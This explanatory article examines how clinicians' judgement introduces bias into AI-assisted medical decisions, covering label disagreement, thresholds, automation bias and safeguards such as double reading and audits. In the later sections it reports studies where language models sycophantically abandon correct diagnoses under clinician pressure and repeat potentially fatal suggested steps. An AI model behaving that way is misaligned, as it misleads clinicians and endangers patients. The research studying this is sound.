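# Clinicians as a source of bias in AI-assisted medical decisions, and whether more reviewers or audits reduce it

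## Where can a clinician's judgement bias a decision made with AI?

An AI-assisted clinical decision is a diagnosis or treatment choice that a clinician makes after seeing an AI system's output. For example, a radiologist may read a scan on which software has boxed a suspicious area, or a doctor may write a prescription while a program checks it for errors. Clinicians' own errors can enter these decisions at several points, although the usual worry is about the software, which may have learned from unrepresentative patients or may fail on a new machine. Clinicians supply much of what the software learns from, sometimes years before the patient arrives, and they decide what to do with its advice.

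Health services mostly try to catch errors by adding people, such as a second reader, a panel or an auditor. How well each safeguard works depends on the kind of error. A second reader will probably see a shadow on a scan that a tired colleague missed, but will be little help if every reader has learned to overlook that sort of shadow.

### One mammogram, five points of entry

Breast screening is a convenient example because the decision is simple and many mistakes become apparent over time. The NHS Breast Screening Programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every three years. Two trained readers examine it and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres to study what happens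 when a Google AI system replaces the second reader. Human judgement is involved at five points for each of those mammograms.

A clinician's judgement can first enter through the labels, the "right answers" attached to the images used to train a system. According to *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, developers can take labels either from radiologists' grades on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, or from pathology, which records what a pathologist saw in the tissue. Grades are plentiful but more subjective, and a system trained on them may learn to flag whatever radiologists find suspicious, whether or not it is cancer.

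Labels based on biopsies are more reliable, but they still depend on judgement. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, the labels came from biopsies, and most women had a biopsy because a radiologist had found something suspicious. A cancer that looked harmless to everyone would rarely get into such a collection. Benign cases may have no biopsy at all. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, the agreement of two radiologists was enough to label a case benign. Pathologists also disagree with each other. In *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), individual pathologists matched a three-person expert panel in 75.3% of 6,900 readings. Agreement is probably higher in everyday practice, since Elmore and colleagues deliberately chose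 difficult specimens.

Bias can also enter through the woman's record, which holds who she is and whether she later turned out to have cancer, because staff do not always complete it. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same Google system on 115,973 women from five screening services. They found that local databases could lack interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds, and they had to add known cases to bring each service up to its reported rate. If a missed cancer is absent from the database, the woman appears healthy and the decision to clear her counts as correct. Records at the two London centres also left ethnicity unspecified for 5% and 10% of women, which makes it harder to learn whether readers or software do worse for some groups.

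Bias can also enter through the information the system receives. Google's system takes exactly four images, two views of each breast. If a file holds several images of the same view, the operator chooses which one to use. Warren and colleagues excluded women with more or fewer than four images, along with women with implants and those who needed repeat images for technical reasons. These women made up 8.7% of the total, and in practice they would still need two human readers. The system also never sees a woman's earlier mammograms. Human readers do, so they can check whether a shadow is new or has been there unchanged for years, which affects what it means.

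Someone must also choose the threshold. The system scores each suspicious area, the highest score becomes the score for the woman, and a score above the threshold counts as an alarm. Two measures describe what a threshold buys:

- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or system correctly flags: true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader or system correctly clears: true negatives divided by the sum of true negatives and false positives.

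Lowering the threshold at which an AI system flags a scan raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, an AI system flagged 282 of 318 breasts with cancer (88.7%) at its developer's recommended threshold. At a lower threshold, where its specificity matched that of human readers, the same software flagged 293 (92.1%) from the same images. The right threshold depends on how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional cancer found, which can't be determined from the images.

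A threshold can also become outdated. Kelly and colleagues used images from 2016 to set theirs at two services, then ran the system on new patients from late 2023 without affecting their care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer X-ray machines were part of the reason, and the human readers had also changed. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The threshold matters more if a low score means that no radiologist looks at the images. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, considered it unclear how to set such a "rule-out" threshold.

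Finally, a clinician sees the output and either accepts it or overrides it by making a final decision that departs from the AI's advice. Google's system shows the reader boxes around suspicious areas but no scores, so a box that barely passed the threshold looks the same as one that passed it easily. Warren and colleagues had pairs of readers settle the cases that needed a further decision. The readers rightly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms in these cases, but they also overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer. Those 93 cases are weaker evidence of poor judgement than they first appear, because most of the cancers came to light only later, and for 36 of the 84 women whose tumour site was on file, the AI had not boxed the tumour.

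### Noise and shared bias

Suppose a patient's true risk of some disease is 16%, and five clinicians estimate it at 8%, 12%, 16%, 20% and 24%. Only one is right, but their average is 16% because the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. This scatter is called noise, which is unpredictable variation between clinicians, or within one clinician, on the same case.

Now suppose the five estimates are 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%. The clinicians agree more closely than before, but all their estimates are too low. The average is 10%, about six points too low, and adding five more clinicians with the same training would leave it near there. This is shared bias, an error in the same direction across many clinicians or cases. Averaging removes noise, at a rate that depends on how independent the clinicians' errors are, but it does not remove shared bias. A hospital that judged the two groups by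 how closely their members agreed would wrongly choose this one.

Noise in clinicians' judgements harms patients even when the errors average out. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes two men who come to a clinic with the same chest pain. One goes home with a diagnosis of muscle strain, and the other gets a referral for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. The clinic's average referral rate may look sensible even though one patient gets too little investigation and another too much. Averaging judgements helps a patient only if several clinicians assess that patient.

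Recall decisions in mammography are noisy. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) examined decisions on 401,682 women by pairs of readers in England who did not know each other's verdicts. The readers agreed on 93.6% of first screens, but most mammograms are plainly normal. Both readers wanted a recall in 5,179 of those screens and only one did in 5,542, so when at least one reader wanted a recall, the two disagreed slightly more often than they agreed. Agreement was lowest when both readers tended to recall many women, apparently because they were recalling different women.

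Such a habit is consistent within one reader, but across the screening service it still acts as noise if other readers err in the opposite direction. If the whole profession errs in the same direction, it becomes a shared bias.

Personal judgement is not itself bias. A sixth clinician might put the risk at 30% because she knows that the patient's mother and sister both had the disease, which the record doesn't show. Her estimate would be an outlier, but she may be the only one who is right about this patient. Readers who compare a mammogram with earlier ones also use evidence that Google's system lacks. Extra evidence can mislead too. Of the 93 women whose cancers the AI flagged and the readers dismissed, three quarters had earlier mammograms on file, compared with about half of all the women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have seen no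 change since the last screen and been reassured.

### Automation bias and under-reliance

Unlike the errors in the last few paragraphs, which clinicians could make without a computer, automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking the evidence. It leads to commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, as when a reader recalls a healthy woman because the software boxed a harmless spot. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a reader clears a woman with a visible tumour because no box appeared.

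The idea comes from aviation, where designers had automated much of the cockpit hoping to reduce pilots' mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, described an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events on their instruments. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events but failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. Overall, students with the aid still did better, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for the others. The participants were undergraduates at a desktop computer, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how often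 pilots or doctors would make these errors. The pattern that carried over is that good advice improves average performance but creates new errors where the advice fails.

Studies in medicine have also found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerting increased them by 86.6%. An early mammography study, summarised in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, found that readers of ambiguous images took the absence of a computer prompt as reassurance. By 2012 Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt had reviewed 74 papers and concluded that automation bias was "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields" (quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*). Workload probably matters too.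 *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links the related problem of complacency to situations where several tasks compete for the operator's attention, and such situations are common in many hospital departments.

Clinicians can also under-rely on AI by rejecting or discounting advice that is right. This error gets less attention than automation bias, but *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes a military case in which a bias against the automation caused harm. Reducing one error can increase the other, since a warning that makes clinicians more suspicious of wrong advice may also make them more suspicious of right advice.

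### The safeguards

*Second reader.* In double reading, two readers assess the same image. The second reader sometimes knows what the first decided, as in four of the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied. A second person may not add an independent opinion. In another of Skitka's experiments, pairs of students made as many omission and commission errors as students working alone. However, the student acting as co-pilot in each pair also had arithmetic to do, and both students were watching the same aid, so the task was quite different from two radiologists reading separately.

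*Arbitration* is a further review that settles whether to recall a patient, usually after two readers disagree, as in Public Health England's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*. A third reader or a small group makes the decision. Some centres send every proposed recall to arbitration, even when both readers agree. A case that both readers clear does not go to arbitration, even if the woman has cancer.

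In a *panel*, several clinicians judge the same case and combine their views by discussion, vote or average. Panels also help set the reference standard, which is the answer (or a test result, such as a biopsy) that researchers treat as correct when they measure accuracy. When the panel's verdict is the standard, measuring accuracy against it can't reveal a bias that the whole panel shares.

Keeping a human in the loop means that a person must review or approve the AI's output before it takes effect. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* treats recall by software alone, without a radiologist, as neither ethically nor legally permissible. Automation bias weakens this safeguard, and Kahn and colleagues conclude from their cases that human review cannot prevent all errors. Cognitive forcing, which requires clinicians to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's,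 is one way to strengthen that review.

An *audit* is a systematic review of many past decisions or outputs to find errors or differences between patient groups. Under the NHS's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, readers discuss their recall and cancer detection rates at a yearly appraisal and take part in reviews of interval cancers. Because an audit covers many cases, it can reveal a bias that no single case would show, but only if staff recorded the outcomes and the patients' characteristics.

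## How do clinicians' judgements shape what the AI says?

Clinicians usually influence an AI system's advice before another clinician accepts or overrides it. They labelled the cases that the system learned from and decided which tests went into the patient's record. With a chatbot, the clinician using it also words the question. Errors introduced in these ways appear to come from the AI alone, so a doctor who checks her judgement against the AI's advice may be comparing it with advice based on the same judgement.

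### Measuring agreement between labellers

For many conditions no test gives the true answer, so developers can't measure directly how good their labels are. They can measure how often labellers agree, but the raw percentage is misleading when most cases are normal. Suppose two readers each recall 10 of the same 100 women and choose the same woman only five times:

| | Reader B recalls | Reader B clears |
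|---|---|---|
| Reader A recalls | 5 | 5 |
| Reader A clears | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 women, which sounds good. But if each had picked 10 women at random, both would recall a given woman with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would clear her with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They would agree 82% of the time without looking at a single image. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement goes beyond this:

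kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) here, or about 0.44. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale on which 0.21 to 0.39 is minimal agreement, 0.40 to 0.59 weak, 0.60 to 0.79 moderate and 0.80 to 0.90 strong. The English mammogram readers in Quinn and colleagues' study agreed on 93.6% of first screens. If both readers in a pair recalled equally often, their counts imply a kappa of about 0.62.

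Kappa can also be high when raw agreement looks unimpressive. In *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two resident physicians matched diagnoses written by AI models to lists of possible answers. They agreed on only 84.6% of items, but kappa was 0.75 because people choosing from several options rarely agree by chance.

Two common variants are Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two labellers, and weighted kappa, which suits ordered grades and treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Kappa values in medicine are often low. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite 0.34 for pathologists judging breast lesions, 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression and 0.085 for annotators looking for pneumonia in chest X-ray reports. A high kappa, like high raw agreement, can result from a bias that the labellers share.

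### Eleven consultants and their eleven models

Sylolypavan and colleagues studied how disagreement between labellers affects the systems trained on their labels. Eleven consultants at Glasgow's Queen Elizabeth University Hospital labelled the same 60 snapshots of intensive-care patients, from A (fairly stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each snapshot held six readings: two drugs, heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and the oxygen the patient was breathing in. The consultants' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then trained a separate model on each consultant's labels, so the models differed only in whose labels they were trained on.

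Next they ran all eleven models on 2,600 readings from HiRID, a dataset from another intensive-care unit. Half the readings came from patients who left the unit alive within the hour, and half from patients who died within the hour. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from −0.01 to 0.48 and averaged 0.255, which is minimal agreement. The models agreed less on patients about to leave (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than on patients about to die (0.267).

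The models reproduced the consultants' grading habits. Consultant C2 gave the middle grade, C, to 3.3% of the Glasgow cases and the worst grade, E, to 10%, while consultant C8 gave C to 36.7% and E to 1.7%. On the outside patients, C2's model gave C to 1.4% and E to 11.2%, while C8's model gave C to 12.5% and E to 1.5%. Each model matched its own consultant's labels well, so careless labelling is an unlikely explanation. The two doctors seem to have had different ideas of what "very ill" means, and a hospital using either model would be applying one doctor's idea without knowing whose it was.

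I would not rely on the exact figures, because 60 cases is a tiny training set and most of the models did badly on the outside data.

Judging from one snapshot also caused part of the disagreement. When the team gave the models five hourly readings per patient and used more lenient cut-offs, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) rose to 0.579 for patients who died, but only to 0.294 for those who went home or to a ward.

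### Voting and discussion

A developer with several labellers usually combines their answers, most simply by majority vote. In Glasgow, a model trained on the majority label of all eleven consultants scored only 0.254 on the outside cases, on an accuracy measure (F1) that runs from 0 to 1. The score rose to 0.438 when the vote included only consultants whose labels a model could reproduce well, which was better than almost every model trained on one consultant's labels. Leaving out inconsistent labellers reduces noise, but it doesn't protect against a consultant who makes the same mistake every time, because consistent mistakes are easy for a model to reproduce.

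Discussion takes longer than voting. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on photographs of the retina, where diabetes can damage small blood vessels. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-step scale, then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. The final grades put 210 photographs at moderate disease or worse. Individually, the specialists had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of these. Their majority vote caught 88.1%, so voting corrected some individual errors but still missed 25 of the 210.

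Many of the signs are tiny, which probably explains much of the difference. If only one of three specialists spots a microaneurysm (a small bulge in a vessel wall), she loses the vote, but in a discussion she can point it out to the others. Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the photographs, and a specialist reviewed the 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' majority vote and the consensus. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of these disagreements, and artefacts that resemble disease, such as dust on the lens, for another 20%. Discussion also revealed that the specialists were using different rules. When deciding whether a patient needed a referral for swelling at the centre of the retina, some had counted fatty deposits across a wider area than others had.

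The comparison favours discussion, because the consensus reached by discussion was also the reference standard. A persuasive specialist could have talked two colleagues out of a correct grade, and the study would have counted the wrong grade as correct. The comparison does show that a high kappa guarantees little. Weighted kappa between the majority grades and the consensus was 0.91, even though the majority vote had missed one in eight of the more serious cases.

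Better labels also made it easier to see whether the software was improving. In one test of the 2017 model, which is now outdated, the team fed it sharper images and measured how well it detected mild or worse disease. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one (0.5 is no better than guessing). The AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus, but seemed to rise only slightly when measured against the majority vote. The better standard was feasible because the team discussed only a small set of images, equal in size to 0.22% of the training collection, and used it to tune the model.

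### When every labeller uses the same scale

A vote or a discussion can correct an error only if somebody on the panel sees it. If all the labellers use the same flawed scale, averaging their labels keeps the flaw, and they have no disagreement to discuss. Radiologists, for example, agree well when they grade arthritis on knee X-rays. *KneeFS-Net* (2026) compared a new model with radiologists' consensus grades. The average weighted kappa between the radiologists was 0.85 on one set of knees and 0.87 on another.

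But these grades are a poor guide to who is in pain. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* includes a case study of work by Pierson and colleagues (2021), who analysed X-rays and pain questionnaires from 4,172 people in the United States. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the radiologists' standard measure of knee arthritis, reduced the gap only to 9.7 points. The remaining gap may have causes outside the knee, such as stress. Alternatively, the grade, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, may miss some of the damage that hurts.

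To tell these apart, Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from each X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee, rather than the radiologist's grade. On 1,295 new patients, adjusting for the network's score reduced the racial gap by 43%, to 6.1 points, compared with a 9% reduction for the radiologists' grade. Networks trained on a diverse group of patients accounted for about 4.9 times as much of the gap as the grade did, but one trained on no Black patients accounted for only 2.3 times as much.

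The choice of label could affect treatment. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that offers knee replacement to patients with severe pain and severe arthritis. When they measured arthritis by the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify rose from 11% to 22%.

The network might have learned something other than joint damage. Dartmouth Health describes how researchers used X-rays from the same project, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, to "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, and mentions differences in X-ray equipment as one kind of clue such models use. Pierson and colleagues had checked for similar problems. Their score still predicted pain within racial and income groups, and they found no sign that it relied on one recruitment site. However,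 they could not say which features of the knee it used, and it explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

More than half of the racial gap also remained. UNC School of Medicine, reporting outside comment on the study, mentions stress from systemic racism as a contributor to pain. Patients' reports of pain are also an imperfect label, but they contain information that ten more radiologists using the same scale would not have added.

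### What gets into the record

Many AI systems learn from routine records, which reflect clinicians' decisions, such as whom to test. Suppose 10% of the patients in each of two towns have a disease, and doctors test 80% of patients in Ashby but only 40% in Barton, choosing them without regard to who is ill. If the test is perfect, the records will show the disease in 8% of Ashby's patients and 4% of Barton's. A model that treats untested patients as healthy will estimate the risk in Barton at half that in Ashby, even though every recorded result is correct. Doctors who follow its advice may then test patients in Barton even less.

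The purpose of a record also affects what staff write in it. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* warns against treating billing codes as diagnoses, because hospitals choose codes with payment in mind and may code two patients with the same illness differently. The definition of an illness can also change. Doctors once treated sepsis as either present or absent but now see it as a spectrum, so an old label may not mean the same thing as a new one.

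Health costs can also serve as a proxy for illness. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites research on an algorithm for allocating health resources, which found that using this proxy may disadvantage Black patients. If one group receives less care for the same illness, its costs are lower and it appears healthier than it is.

Language models' answers can also depend on how a case is written up. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), researchers inserted either a repeat of an earlier clinical finding or irrelevant text into the same case. Neither added new diagnostic information, yet the models' next responses differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. A doctor who copies yesterday's note into today's might therefore give a finding extra weight without meaning to, although the experiment did not use copied notes. The researchers also planted evidence for a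 wrong diagnosis in 318 cases, which reduced accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points. The models still gave the wrong diagnosis too much probability after they had received all the genuine evidence.

### A doctor's suspicion in the prompt

Clinicians who consult a chatbot often mention what they suspect. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how this affects the chatbot's answers, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight language models in 21 versions with different reasoning settings. Each version received the case alone, then again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. The list was either an expert's, which included the right diagnosis, or the kind an inexperienced clinician might write, which left it out.

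The expert list made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis. Some of this gain probably came from copying, since the answer was on the list. The flawed list made them 5.4 points less likely on average to include it, but the effect varied widely by model. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro dropped almost none. GPT-5 dropped 10.4 points without extended reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

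Bad advice about what to do next was harder to keep out of the models' answers. Expert clinicians had rated how much harm each flawed next step could cause. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, each at its highest reasoning setting.

Lopez and colleagues then tried keeping only the suggestions that a model made in more than half of its runs. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through from 32.1% to 5.3% and kept about 73% of the helpful ones. With GPT-4o, 29.6% still got through because the model repeated them in most of its runs, and this method removes only less frequent errors.

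AI models can also be swayed more by an opinion when they are told it comes from clinicians. Fang and colleagues gave seven models the evidence from 1,035 cases in stages and asked for a diagnosis. They then told the models that other people favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. Final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 points lower when those people were experienced clinicians than when they were neighbours with no medical training. Because the prompts also differed in other ways, the team tested GPT-5-mini with prompts that differed only in how they described the source. Accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbours, a smaller but still clear gap. On the largest set of cases, all four models built for medicine had bigger gaps than the three general-purpose models.

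Fang and colleagues also tested prompts describing five clinicians who disagreed. When the prompt named both the right and the wrong diagnosis without any votes, GPT-5-mini was correct in 82.9% of cases. Adding that only one of the five clinicians supported the right diagnosis lowered this to 62.4%, and adding that four did raised it to 90.0%, although the symptoms and test results stayed the same. Using the votes makes sense if the clinicians reached their views independently. If they share a bias that leads them to the wrong diagnosis, the AI's agreement makes that diagnosis look better supported than it is.

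Older models could be very easy to sway. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, a simulated patient's wrong self-diagnosis lowered ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by 39 points, compared with 7 to 9 points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The newer models that Lopez and colleagues tested mostly did better than GPT-4o when given a clinician's flawed list. But even when a model corrects a patient's false assumption, the rest of its answer can still help the patient carry on with a bad plan. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians examined ten answers in which GPT-5 had made such a correction, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

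Researchers often describe this tendency to go along with the user as sycophancy. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) measures it on cases that a model first gets right, and counts a failure if the model gives a wrong diagnosis at any later turn. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even though doctors are often right when they object. According to Fang and colleagues, the same work separately tests how models that start out wrong respond to valid corrective evidence. Lopez and colleagues also tested both situations. When a clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, the GPT-5 versions with extended reasoning gave up a correct answer only 5.6% to 7.3% of the time. When the models were wrong and the clinician was right, they accepted the correction only 26.3% to 27.5% of the time. GPT-4o gave way in nearly every case, whether the clinician was right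 or wrong.

Clinicians can reduce the effect by admitting doubt. Lopez and colleagues added a line to the clinician's message saying that she was not confident in her reasoning. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then gave the correct diagnoses they had missed when shown the flawed list, and they still benefited from good lists. However, the added line did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps. For models that are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask for the AI's diagnosis before sharing their own.

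### Physicians as graders of chatbots

Physicians also help decide which chatbot answers count as good. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, includes physicians' verdicts on whether an answer meets a written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Physicians who judged the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. OpenAI put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%.

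The 22.5% disagreement rate looks worse after correcting for chance. The physicians decided that an answer met the criterion 77% of the time, so two of them choosing at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, so the disagreement rate implies a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of roughly 0.36.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out important information, compared with 13.2% of cases with no marked uncertainty. Perhaps each grader fills the gaps by imagining a slightly different patient. Medical uncertainty doesn't seem to be the reason for disagreement, since physicians disagreed in only 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. Together, these uncertainty categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences between physicians explained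 only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so strict and lenient grading is not the main reason either. No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of the remaining variation came from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

Disagreement among the physicians limits what the test can measure. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded answers automatically, it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, so closer agreement with one set of physicians would not necessarily mean better grading. Cases on which the physicians agree are safer to learn from, but if they all share a mistaken habit, they will pass an answer that follows it, and an automatic grader built to match them probably will too.

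## How often do clinicians accept AI advice that is wrong?

Published rates range from about 7% to about 80%, largely because researchers count different things. Some count every wrong answer clinicians give after seeing wrong advice, including those they would have got wrong on their own. Others count only the cases where clinicians switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

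### Wrong advice about images

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported some of the largest effects in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale of suspicion for cancer. Before deciding, each radiologist saw a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI system. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the screen also offered a heatmap colouring the parts of the image that the software supposedly relied on. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

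| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's advice was wrong. The inexperienced group rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Deferring to the AI may have been reasonable for someone with five months' practice who had just seen it be right ten times in a row.

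The radiologists never read the mammograms without AI, so the 60-point gap in the first row combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. For example, if the inexperienced group would have got 55% right alone, then right advice raised their accuracy by about 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 35.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham in which ten readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. With the tool, the readers made more omission errors, and their median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that it failed to mark fell from 71% to 39%.

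False alarms had the opposite effect. On the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, meaning that readers correctly cleared more healthy women. Each mark carried a score from 0 to 100, and a low score may have reassured readers who already found the spot suspicious. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers wanted a recall when reading alone. Only two did with AI, although the tool had put three marks on the images, the highest scoring 35.

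Alternatively, the readers may have recalled fewer women in the second round whatever the AI displayed, which would also lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Eye tracking gave some support to automation bias. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on points in the image slightly less often than when they read alone (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time. It is hard to tell how much of the drop in sensitivity these small differences explain.

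Clinicians who know the harmless lookalikes well may be less likely to be misled by an AI's false alarm. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* covers scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. In some scans, the AI wrongly marked normal variations in the shape of an artery as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

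### Explanations and training

If the software showed its reasons, clinicians might be able to spot the bad ones. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and laboratory results. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

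Clinicians in one study assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased models lowered it by 11.3.

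Half the participants also saw heatmaps of what the model had relied on in the X-ray. Some highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have been a warning. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with heatmaps, about 2.3 points less than without them. The 95% confidence interval for that difference was −2.7 to 7.2, so heatmaps may have a modest benefit, but the experiment is not good evidence for one. Many participants may not have known what to look for. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two thirds were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

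Radiologists followed altered AI advice about half as often when they also saw heatmaps, in an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps, at least a month apart. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the altered advice came before the radiologist's own decision, radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them.

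The two results may be compatible. In Milan the researchers altered the AI's recommendation, so the heatmap probably still pointed to the right part of the breast and gave readers a reason to doubt the category beside it. In Jabbour's experiment the model itself was biased, and clinicians had to recognise from the heatmap that the model's reasoning made no sense. Practice could also explain some of the improvement in Milan, because the radiologists saw the heatmaps only in the last of three rounds with the same images.

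Training clinicians to question AI is another option. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

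The physicians whose AI advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases for physicians given the planted errors and 90.5% for the others.

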